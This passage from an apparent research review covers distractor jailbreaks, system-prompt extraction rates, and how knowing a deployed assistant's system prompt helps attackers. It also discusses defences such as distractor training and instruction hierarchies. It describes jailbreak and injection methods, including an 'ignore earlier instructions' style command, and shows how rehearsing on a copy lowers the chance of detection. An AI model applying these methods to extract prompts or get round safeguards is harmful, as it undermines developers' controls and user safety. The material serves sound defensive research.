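In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded 80 harmful requests with long, harmless text instead of extra tasks. They counted a reply as a success only if a classifier judged that it fulfilled the harmful aim. Longer text raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference of about five requests.

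On Mistral-7B, longer text reduced refusals, but the success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. The model apparently became less able to carry out the requests, so steering experiments that count only refusals may misjudge the change in harmful answers.

Shah and colleagues describe context length as a main cause, but two of their other experiments suggest a narrower one. In prompts of about 20,000 tokens with the same content, the attack was most successful when the request came before the harmless text and much less successful when it came after. Replacing the harmless text with unrelated web code also made the attack much weaker, even though the prompts were just as long.

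They suggest that text on a related topic draws attention away from the request, while the model largely ignores unrelated text. They did not measure attention, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the puzzle experiments, where the reasoning also came between the harmful request and the final answer. In both cases, the amount of text the model attends to after the request may matter more than the total length of the context.

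The result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that batches of questions weakened refusal more when the added questions were unrelated to the harmful one. But the model had to answer the added questions, so it could not ignore them. Both findings can be true if unrelated text is harmless only when nothing in the prompt makes the model use it. Du and colleagues' test with the tasks in earlier turns also suggests this.

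One experiment could test whether added tasks weaken refusal by lengthening the prompt, weakening the refusal signal or moving it to a different direction. It would use the same harmless tasks in two versions, one that requires answers and one that doesn't. For each version, the experimenters would compute a refusal direction, then test whether refusal could be restored with that direction or with the one computed from requests without the tasks. If length were the cause, both versions would weaken refusal equally. If the tasks only weakened the signal, either direction would restore refusal. If they moved the signal, mainly the direction computed with the tasks present would restore refusal. If neither direction worked, the most likely explanation would be that the later layers use the signal differently.

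## How outsiders learn the default context

In most of the experiments above, the researchers wrote the system prompt themselves or left it out, so they knew nearly everything the model read. Someone who attacks a deployed application starts without that knowledge but can often get it easily, because some companies publish their system prompts and many models reveal theirs to a persistent user.

### What the text reveals

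If the garden shop's visitor could read the assistant's default context, they would learn the exact wording of the rule about short answers and where it appears among the other rules. They would also see the stock search and order lookup tools, the format each tool expects, and which cases the developer had thought of. A prompt with a rule about weedkiller but none about vandalism suggests that the developer relied on the model's training to handle questions like the one about the sign.

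Real system prompts consist mostly of instructions for running the product. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) used keyword matching to sort the text of 407 published, leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, 12% concerned formatting and style, and 5% concerned safety policy. The sorting was rough, since an automated check judged the category correct for only 35 of 48 sampled passages, but such errors probably don't explain the gap between tools and safety. Among rules with emphatic words such as "never" or "must not", those about tools outnumbered those about harmful content by eleven to one.

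An outsider's knowledge of a default context can be in one of four states:

| State | What the outsider has | Example from the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Every word and marker, in order | The developer has put the application's full code online |
| Partial text | Some passages, or the sense of the rules without their wording | The visitor has the system prompt but not the tool descriptions |
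| Correct guess | A standard default that the application does in fact use | The developer kept the software's built-in system prompt, and the visitor assumed so |
| None | Only what the product shows to everyone | The visitor has just opened the chat window |

Nayan and colleagues count a prompt as leaked if the recovered text is verbatim, nearly verbatim or equivalent in meaning. Only verbatim text is exact text as defined in the table. A visitor can learn the rules from a good paraphrase, but its tokens differ from the original's, so a copy of the assistant built from it might respond differently.

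Exact text also goes out of date. Patsakis and colleagues compared successive versions of prompts for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and found that thousands of words could change between releases.

Prompts are easier to guess when developers reuse each other's text. Half of the five-word sequences in one prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. The sentence stating the model's identity differs only in the product's name. Someone who had read Cline's prompt could therefore have guessed much of CodeBuddy's, but would have had to test the guess to confirm it.

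According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, attackers can almost certainly work out many of an application's rules and format restrictions just by using it and watching its replies.

### Publication, open models and leaks

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024, starting with three Claude 3 and 3.5 models (Willison, 2024). According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company now publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. The page covers only Anthropic's own apps, so it doesn't include the system prompt that a garden shop, for example, writes for an assistant built on Claude.

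Patsakis and colleagues compared five of these published prompts with leaked files for the same models. The last column gives the share of the published text's five-word sequences that also appear in the leaked file.

| Model | Published words | Words in leaked file | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
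| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

If the leaked files are genuine, the published page contains only about a seventh of the full text. Most of the missing material describes tools. Safety rules took up 34.5% of the published prompts on average (roughly 1,100 words) but only 8.9% of the leaked files (roughly 1,800 words), so the published versions probably leave out some safety rules as well.

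The overlap supports only the parts of the leaked files that match the published page, because a forger could have started from that page and invented the rest. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 does not necessarily mean that its file is fake, because Anthropic uses several versions of its prompts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full system prompts for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the indicator is part of its comparison of AI companies.

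Even when a company publishes its full system prompt, outsiders can rely on the text only if the company keeps it up to date. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies from Grok partly on a sentence in its system prompt. Willison looked for that sentence in the history of the prompts xAI had published and did not find it. Readers who trusted that history would have wrongly believed they had the exact text. Willison suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

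Anyone can download an open-weight model's chat template and see its formatting markers. Some developers also supply a recommended system prompt, like Llama 2's safety prompt, or a default that the software inserts, like the one for Dream-7B. Outsiders can therefore guess the default context correctly if an application keeps these settings, but the organisation hosting the model can replace them. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that the Chinese company Zhipu released its leading model's weights but did not disclose the system prompt of its own hosted service.

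Leaked prompts circulate in public collections, so once one person extracts a prompt, others can read it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that such collections cover more than 30 AI products, including the coding assistants Cursor and Devin, and sometimes include their tool definitions. Patsakis and colleagues drew on four collections and could not verify the accuracy, completeness or date of most files. Finding nearly the same text in several collections is some evidence that it is genuine, unless they copied it from one another.

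### How often extraction works

Researchers have measured success at scale for only one of these routes, prompt extraction. The reported success rates are similar, around 70% to 90%, but they measure different things.

In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that developers had kept the system prompt confidential in 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%) on Poe, a platform where people build and share chatbots. They then attacked 50 Poe applications with queries that software had optimised on stand-in models. Combining the responses to several queries reproduced the real prompt word for word in 68% of cases (95% interval about 54% to 79%). A single optimised query did so in 42% of cases, and the handwritten queries of two earlier studies did so in 20% and 2%.

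This is the strictest test of the group, because a paraphrase or a missing sentence counted as a failure. But scoring an exact match requires knowing the prompt. If the 50 came from applications that did not hide their prompts, the rate might not hold for applications that do.

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions added by users. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of the custom GPTs it tested revealed their prompts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract describes an analysis of 14,904 custom GPTs, gives the share as 92.20% in the abstract and 92.90% in the main text.

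The second figure fits the paper's results by category, which add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 custom GPTs. For two of the nine categories, the researchers considered only 200 custom GPTs each. The rate therefore seems to be based on less than a third of the 14,904. They scored each response 1 if the custom GPT was vulnerable and 0 if not, which does not show whether the recovered text was complete or even genuine, since a model can make up plausible instructions. The same query failed on all eight standard ChatGPT models they tried, so OpenAI's own prompts seem to have been harder to obtain than its customers' prompts.

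Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, did more to rule out invented text. They tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms (OpenAI's store, Poe and four Chinese-owned services). Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was real. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and required at least seven replies with consistent content. Two researchers then reviewed the replies separately. This standard could miss some leaks. A query that drew out the prompt half the time would meet it only about 17% of the time, though an attacker might need just one success.

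Repeated agreement is still weaker evidence than a comparison with the original. In tests where the true prompt was available, *Just Ask* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between how closely repeated extractions agreed with each other and how closely they matched the true prompt. But it cautions that agreement does not measure accuracy when there is no original to compare against. A developer could plant a decoy prompt that the model repeats every time. "Consistent content" also allows for differences in wording, so the 1,064 leaks may not all be exact texts.

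About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions in their prompts against doing so. Yang and colleagues conclude that these instructions offer limited protection, but the figure alone can't establish that, because nobody knows how common such instructions were among the applications that did not leak.

In their project, Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code, changing its approach when it failed. It succeeded with 296 models, or 86% of the 346 that were available and suitable for the test.

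A response counted only if it contained the whole code, but the code was a short string in a prompt that the researchers had written, without the tools or other components of a real application. One success was enough, even after many failed attempts. The result shows that most of these models can be made to disclose something from the system prompt against instructions, but not how likely an attacker is to recover a company's prompt of several thousand words.

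### Secrecy and publication

Developers have commercial reasons to hide a system prompt. Hui and colleagues describe it as intellectual property because an application's quality may depend heavily on it. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained the core task and rules, enough for someone to rebuild the application's functions.

Some prompts contain more sensitive material. Yang and colleagues found developers' personal details in 2.9% of the leaked prompts and access secrets, such as keys to paid services, in 1.6%. Another 0.8% disclosed internal instructions, mostly a platform's own rules against jailbreaks and injections, which could help an attacker evade them. When Anthropic started publishing its prompts, some people in the industry warned that criminals might benefit, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*,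 which played down the added threat.

OWASP says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords should not be in the prompt, and an application that relies on the prompt to stop one customer from reading another's orders needs a permission check outside the model. OWASP accepts that disclosure can help an attacker, and in one of its scenarios an attacker extracts a prompt and then bypasses its rules. But it sees the main risk as developers relying on the prompt to keep secrets or enforce security.

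The extraction rates support this advice. Even if the true rate for a given product were half of what these studies report, a developer could not safely assume the text would stay hidden. A business can still reasonably want secrecy because it may delay a casual copycat.

The argument for publishing system prompts is that it makes companies accountable. xAI said that it leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. Earlier in 2025, Grok had told users that its creators had instructed it to accept a racist conspiracy theory, and xAI attributed this to an employee's unauthorised changes. If a company publishes every change, outsiders can check an explanation like that. Publication also lets researchers test a model with the system prompt its users get, which can affect the attack success rate.

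The garden shop can follow OWASP's advice for a password or a permission check by moving it out of the default context. But the instruction to answer briefly has to stay there for the model to follow it, so anyone who extracts the prompt can read it.

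## Why knowing the default context makes an attack more reliable

An attacker who has read the garden shop's system prompt still uses the same chat window as everyone else, so the knowledge helps only with choosing what to send. Decision theorists call the benefit of learning a fact before making a choice the value of information, and it can be calculated the same way for attacks.

### The best attack for each context

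Let p(a, c) be the chance that attack a succeeds under default context c, and P(c) the probability that the application uses c. An attacker who doesn't know the context must choose one attack for all of them, and can expect at best

V₀ = maxₐ Σ_c P(c) p(a, c).

An attacker who knows the context can choose a different attack for each one, and can expect

V₁ = Σ_c P(c) maxₐ p(a, c).

V₁ is never below V₀, because an informed attacker can always ignore the information and use the same attack everywhere.

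Suppose the shop's assistant is equally likely to have either of two system prompts, and the visitor has two attacks to choose from:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Attack B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Better attack for each prompt | 60% | 50% | 55% |

A visitor who doesn't know the prompt does best with A, which succeeds 35% of the time on average. Knowing the prompt raises the average to 55%. It also makes success depend less on which prompt is in use, since the visitor's chance is then 60% or 50%, rather than 60% or 10%.

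The gain is zero when one attack is best in every context. If B worked only 5% of the time under the second prompt, the visitor would choose A under either prompt. A's success rate would still depend heavily on the system prompt, but knowing the prompt would not change the choice. To show that knowing the context helps, a study must therefore show that the best attack differs between contexts, not only that success rates do.

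Wrong information can lower the chance of success. A visitor who trusts an outdated leak and picks the wrong attack succeeds only 10% of the time, whichever prompt is in use. In this example, following a leak beats always choosing A only if the leak is right more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the time.

Extra attempts can make up for missing knowledge. If attempts are independent, an uninformed visitor who tries A and then B succeeds at least once 59.5% of the time, slightly more often than an informed visitor who tries once. An informed visitor who tries twice succeeds at least once 79.5% of the time. With enough attempts, both rates approach 100% and the advantage shrinks to almost nothing.

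### How the knowledge could help with distractors

Knowing the developer's rules lets an attacker choose harmless tasks that fit them or contradict them. If the shop's system prompt limits the assistant to gardening, the assistant may decline the translation and the list of rivers as off topic, and decline the question about the sign along with them. Tasks about plants would avoid this problem. If a format instruction repeats one of the developer's rules, it comes from both the developer and the user, which on the competing objectives account should make the model less willing to break it by refusing. If an instruction contradicts a rule, the model has to choose between them, and the result depends on whether it ranks the developer above the user. The same list of tasks could therefore work well against one shop's assistant and badly against another's.

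The system prompt also shows how many instructions the model already has to follow. An attacker could use this to estimate how many tasks to add to weaken refusal without making the model answer badly. The benefit may be small, though, because the effect in Kim and colleagues' batches levelled off after the first few questions, so a rough guess might work as well as an exact count.

Finally, an attacker with the text can rehearse by giving the same model the same default context, trying many attacks on this copy and sending only the best one to the real application. With an open-weight model, the copy can run on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else sees the failures. With a commercial model, the attacker can enter the text as the system prompt of a new application. The shop won't see those attempts, but the company that runs the model can.

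Rehearsal reduces the number of live attempts an attacker needs, so the defender has fewer chances to notice the attack. Suppose the shop's monitoring flags each live attempt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. An attacker who makes thirty attempts would escape notice about 21% of the time, and one who makes two would escape about 90% of the time. Real attempts by one visitor are not independent. Nayan and colleagues point out that repeated exchanges can add up to stronger evidence than any one of them provides alone, so thirty related attempts may be even easier to spot than this calculation suggests.

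Many automated attacks rely on calling the target model repeatedly. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that their published success rates are hard to compare because each method sets its own limit on the number of calls. An attacker with a copy of the application can make most of these calls to the copy before contacting the real application.

An attacker who has to extract the prompt first saves fewer live queries, because extraction uses some too. Using a published or leaked prompt avoids those queries. Tests on a copy can also give misleading results if the copy lacks the application's tool descriptions or the separate filters that check its messages.

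Attackers who don't have the default context can practise on substitutes. Yang and colleagues simulated this in a test of prompt extraction, where the attacker refined queries on ten known system prompts before using them against ten unseen ones. Practising on an exact copy of the default context is more useful only to the extent that attacks don't transfer from one context to another.

### Whether attacks carry over between contexts

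*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this on models from 2023. The experimenters used a program that searches for jailbreaks by varying existing ones. For each model, they collected 300 successful jailbreaks under each of three conditions: a short system message asking for helpful, respectful and honest behaviour, a long one forbidding harmful content, and no system message. They then tried each set under the other two conditions. The table shows the percentage that still worked.

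| Message during search → message during test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None → short | 16.7 | 31.0 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| None → long | 13.6 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 93.7 |
| Short → none | 80.6 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 96.3 |
| Short → long | 38.0 | 13.7 | 57.0 | 97.0 |
| Long → none | 91.0 | 36.3 | 67.7 | 95.7 |
| Long → short | 83.6 | 34.3 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

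On GPT-3.5 Turbo, most jailbreaks found without a system message failed when one was added, so an attacker who tested only on the bare model would have had a poor idea of what worked in an application. But jailbreaks found under the long message mostly worked under the other two conditions. An attacker who didn't know the message could therefore have prepared for the strictest one and lost little. On Vicuna-13B, almost all jailbreaks worked under all three conditions, so knowing the message would hardly have helped.

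Part of each drop may be due to chance. The experimenters kept only jailbreaks that had worked during the search, and some of those would fail on a second try even under the same message. They did not measure how many, because they did not repeat the test under the original message. The effect of chance looks serious for Llama-2-7B-chat. Of the jailbreaks found under the long message, 34.3% worked under the short message and 36.3% with no message, but only 29.3% worked under a close paraphrase of the long message. If the change of message were the main cause, the paraphrase should have had the smallest effect.

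The same paper describes a program that repeatedly rewrote and combined system messages, keeping those that resisted the most jailbreaks. Against 700 jailbreaks not used in this search, the best message cut the success rate to 0.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% on Llama-2-13B-chat, but the rate was still 41.4% on Vicuna-13B. These attacks had all been prepared for other messages, so the result shows how well a new message stops attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who could practice against the message might do much better. A message that made the model refuse every request would also reduce the success rate to 0%.

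*RAID* (2025) similarly reports that system prompts make attacks on Llama-2-7B harder. One existing method, COLD-Attack, succeeded on 50% of requests under a basic system prompt and 20% under a more complex one.

These were mostly messages about good behaviour, unlike the shop's instructions about stock and short answers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts with no safety purpose in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared three kinds of attack without a system prompt, then ran them unchanged under five prompts that each gave the model a personality trait. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, LAA adjusts the attack using the target's token probabilities, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks with full access to the model. The table shows the attacks' percentage success rates on Llama-2-7B over 50 harmful requests.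 The last row and the averages apply the value-of-information calculation to these results, counting all six contexts as equally likely.

| Attack | No prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 | 24.0 |
| AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17.0 |
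| Best for each context | 16 | 16 | 58 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 28.3 |

LAA's success rate rose from 2% to 58% when only the system prompt changed. Yet knowing the context would raise an attacker's expected success only from 24.0% to 28.3%, because LAA is the best choice on average and, in most of the contexts where AutoDAN beats it, the difference is small. Even this gain may be an overestimate. Each request changes the measured success rate by two percentage points, so the results are noisy, and picking the highest one in each context favours results that were high by chance.

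For the other six models that Park and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives a gain of zero, because LAA matched or beat the other two attacks in every context. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, LAA's success ranged from 38% to 90% depending on the context, but neither of the other attacks ever did better.

This isn't conclusive, because the attacker could choose from only three attacks, none of them adapted to the system prompts. Park and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the context could tailor an attack to it. Adding tailored attacks to the original three would mean that the best result for each context could rise but not fall.

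The jump to 58% also depends on the requests and on how much randomness is used in sampling. On two other test sets, LAA never succeeded on Llama-2-7B under any of the six contexts, even though those tests judged success with a list of refusal phrases, which usually overcounts successes. Park and colleagues turned off random sampling in the main test. When they increased the randomness, LAA's results under different system prompts moved closer together.

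Ordinary job descriptions had large effects too. Park and colleagues tested LAA with 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as ones for an English tutor and a data analyst. On Llama-2-7B, LAA succeeded between 10% and 86% of the time, compared with 2% without a role prompt. On Llama-2-13B, it succeeded between 4% and 64% of the time, compared with 14%. It was hard to tell from a role whether it would raise or lower the success rate. The highest rate came from a philosophy tutor prompt on the 13B model and a creative writing coach prompt on the 7B model.

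They tested whether exact wording matters by rewriting each personality prompt ten times and running LAA on Llama-2-13B. The five traits kept the same order by average attack success rate, so the meaning of a prompt had a consistent effect. But for every trait, the rewrites had a higher average success rate than the original prompt, by about 12 percentage points overall. An attacker who has only a good paraphrase of the context may therefore learn whether it raises or lowers the success rate, yet misjudge how often an attack will succeed.

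The model's activations may help explain these differences. In Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated successful from failed attacks just before the reply began. The average position of a system prompt's runs along this direction correlated strongly with its success rate (r = 0.94). The correlation was weaker when they applied the direction to the shared role prompts (r = 0.61). They did not steer the model along this direction, so they could not tell whether it causes the difference.

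### Attackers with and without the prompt

A more direct test compares the success of an attacker who has the system prompt with that of one who doesn't. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, came close to this with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. They extracted its system prompt, then had a red-teaming model analyse the prompt for weaknesses, write a jailbreak, and revise it after each failure using GPT-4V's reply.

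The task was to get GPT-4V to name the people in 100 photographs of public figures, which OpenAI had trained it not to do. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any real person's name, even the wrong one.

| Prompt | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak built from the system prompt | 59% | 5% | 0% |
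| Same, edited by hand | 99% | 82% | 54% |

The top figure is 98.7% before rounding, and the model named the right person in 95% of cases. The system prompt does not explain all of this, because the human editors also added a required opening, a ban on refusal words and an invented scenario. The standard jailbreak had only the first two, and no test gave the editors the same freedom without the system prompt. The automatic method never succeeded in Thai, so the editing mattered a great deal.

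Wu and colleagues' best evidence is a smaller comparison. The automatic method found a working jailbreak within two rounds in 27% of runs when it had the system prompt (another passage gives about 39%), and in none when it didn't. If the true rate without the prompt were also 27%, all ten runs in a set of ten would fail about 4% of the time, so the comparison is convincing only if there were reasonably many runs. It also shows only that the prompt sped up the search, since the method might have succeeded without it given more rounds.

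Their attacks still worked when they paraphrased the system prompt, which led them to suggest that knowing its meaning may be enough.

Wu and colleagues also found that changing a system prompt could lower success, but they tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an open model. When a detailed prompt told the 13-billion-parameter version not to identify people, the rate at which it named them fell from 44.7% to 4.1%. With less compression of the model, the rate fell from 67.1% to 8.2%. In the same two settings, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version fell much less, from 57.6% to 35.3% and from 76.5% to 63.5%. The experiment used direct questions, not jailbreaks built from the new prompt, so it does not show that an attacker who knew the prompt would have failed.

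Partial knowledge can also help a little. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested a banking assistant built on GPT-4o, with hostile instructions hidden in the data it read. The attack succeeded 12.7% of the time with generic forms of address and 16.8% when it used the correct names of the user and the model. A wrong guess at either name lowered the rate to 11.1%. The value-of-information argument predicts this pattern, but the differences are small. The main experiments paired 16 tasks with four versions of the attack. If this experiment did the same, the gain from correct names is about three cases out of 64.

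*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. The researchers ran GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, some written for the test and some from real products, and tried to recover them with six extraction methods. They then used each recovered text in an injection attack meant to make the model output a fixed, harmless sentence. The table shows how many of the original prompt's key terms each method recovered and how often the attack worked.

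| Extraction method | Key terms recovered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| O2P | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| RTS | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% |
| ExtraHerO (Li and colleagues' own) | 30.9% | 76.7% |

The rise from 13.3% to 76.7% overstates the value of knowing the default context, because the wording of the attack changed too. Without an extracted prompt, the attack used an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions. With one, it presented the sentence as an acknowledgement and included the extracted text. The success rate tripled with O2P even though O2P recovered almost none of the key terms, so much of that increase probably came from the new wording.

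All six attacks with extracted text used the same wording, which makes the differences in their success rates more informative. Success generally rose with the quality of the extraction, with a gap of 36 percentage points between the worst and best methods. This is fair evidence that a more accurate copy of the prompt helps, but the extracted texts also differed in length and format. Li and colleagues could have checked whether those differences mattered by inserting an unrelated system prompt of similar length.

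The target sentence was harmless, so the attack did not have to overcome the model's safety training. The experiment measures how easily an attacker can divert a model from its job, and the results might be different for dangerous requests that the model would normally refuse.

They also attacked six agents that operate phones, websites or computers. Extracted prompts usually helped there too, though success fell on one web agent, BrowserUse. Even there, knowing a tool's name and purpose let the attackers send the agent to a page of their choosing, while someone without that knowledge would have had to guess which tools the agent had.

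### Attacks that succeed without the knowledge

Many jailbreaks work without any of this information. Kim and colleagues used batches of unrelated questions to get harmful answers from leading 2026 models more than half the time on one test set, without adapting the batches to a system prompt. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) describes attacks developed entirely on a stand-in model, with no information from the eventual target. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that, in the large survey of custom GPTs, even more of the GPTs were vulnerable to role-play attacks than to prompt extraction.

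These results show that attacks can succeed without knowledge of the default context, and they limit how much that knowledge can add. If a generic attack succeeds 95% of the time, knowing the context can raise its success rate by at most five percentage points. A batch attack that succeeds on 52% of requests could improve by up to 48 points, though a tailored version might gain none. The knowledge should matter most against applications that resist generic attacks and block users after a few failures.

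No published study appears to vary distractor instructions and knowledge of the context independently. In both Wu and colleagues' study and Li and colleagues' study, the attacker who knew more about the context also gave the model more to do. Wu and colleagues' editors added an invented scenario, which can act as a distractor, only to jailbreaks built from the system prompt. The extracted prompts in Li and colleagues' study are long lists of harmless instructions, and the attack without an extracted prompt included no comparable list.

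An experiment could test whether knowing the default context helps distractor attacks in particular or jailbreaks in general. Attackers with and without access to the system prompt would each attempt the harmful request with and without distractors, with the same number of attempts in all four conditions. Suppose knowing the system prompt raised the success rate from 5% to 10% without distractors and from 40% to 70% with them. The gains would be 5 and 30 percentage points, so the advantage specific to distractors would be 25 points. If the gains were equal, knowing the default context would help distractor attacks no more than other jailbreaks.

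## Defences against distraction and against attackers who know the context

The garden shop's developer can't stop visitors from adding harmless tasks to a message, and OWASP advises against relying on the system prompt staying secret. The developer can choose a model trained to resist distraction, add safety rules to the system prompt, put a separate filter around the model, or change the prompt between sessions. The company that trains the model can also repair its preference data, and anyone with access to the activations can try to restore refusal by steering them. These defences address different parts of the mechanism, and most of their tests did not use distractor jailbreaks.

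### Training on distractors

If refusal fails because safety training left out messages with several tasks, the obvious remedy is to train on such messages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried similar training in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, but they measured whether models completed their assigned task correctly, not whether the models refused harmful requests.

The system prompt set a task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. The attack inserted an unrelated problem, from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics, into the user's message, and added an instruction that conflicted with the task, such as always choosing a particular option. According to the abstract, this reduced accuracy by up to 60%, but some reported drops are larger. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of problem.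 Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%.

Ordinary injections, which gave the conflicting instruction without a problem to solve, also brought DeepSeek-R1's accuracy below 1%, so the added problems were not always the cause of low accuracy. DeepSeek-Llama-8B provides better evidence of distraction, because its accuracy was 50.4% with ordinary injections but 17.1% when the attack included a programming problem.

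To train models to ignore the distractors, Zhang and colleagues inserted them into everyday prompts, collected responses from other models and selected those that kept to the original task. They used about 5,100 responses for supervised fine-tuning and 1,500 pairs for DPO, which the abstract calls reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux in per cent, with distractors in every column except the first.

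| Model | No distractors, before training | Before training | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, although DPO used fewer examples. The best result, a gain of 53 points for Qwen-3-8B, still left the model 26 points below its accuracy without distractors. The training data also used the same categories of distractor as the test, so an unfamiliar kind might lower accuracy more.

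It is unclear how much of this would carry over to refusal, because the correct behaviour is different. Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to ignore the added task, but the garden shop's visitor is entitled to a translation and a list of rivers, so the assistant should provide both and decline only the question about the sign. The training responses would need to do the harmless tasks and refuse the harmful one. The closest evidence is the small experiment in *When Choices Become Risks*, which restored refusal in one format by training on both harmful and harmless questions.

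### Ranking instructions by source

Another approach is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by who gave them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, rank the system message first, then the developer, the user and the output of tools. They define the policy with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Going down the ranking,

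Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. At the garden shop, the developer's rule about brevity rules out all long replies. The translation and list of rivers that the visitor wants fit in a short reply, so the assistant should provide them. If the visitor demanded a long essay, no reply would satisfy both the visitor and the developer, and the assistant should ignore the demand.

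But the question about the sign doesn't conflict with a rule about brevity either. The harmless tasks and the harmful request all come from the visitor, so they have the same rank and the hierarchy gives no reason to refuse any of them. It defends against a distractor jailbreak only if a higher-ranking message also forbids helping with crime.

Models from 2024 were poor at following such a ranking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested six of them on 1,200 prompts where the system message and the user gave incompatible instructions about form, such as whether to answer in English or French. When a prompt contained only one of these instructions, the models followed it 74.8–90.8% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, they obeyed the system message only 9.6–45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model. Telling the model that it must always follow the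 system's rule helped in some cases, but the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on short prompts.

Newer training has improved considerably on this. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote user messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules. This attacker could read the higher-ranking instructions and test its messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini before choosing one. It therefore had the same advantages as a visitor who has the shop's system prompt and a copy of its assistant.

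Training raised the average score across 16 tests of rule-following from 84.1% to 94.1%. On one of these tests, Mu and colleagues' set of system prompts with unrelated worked examples as distractors, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. In Guo and colleagues' tests of conversations about potentially harmful topics, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% for the original model to 0.7% for the trained model with a safety policy in its system prompt. The trained model was also safer than the original model given the same policy, so the policy does not explain the whole improvement.

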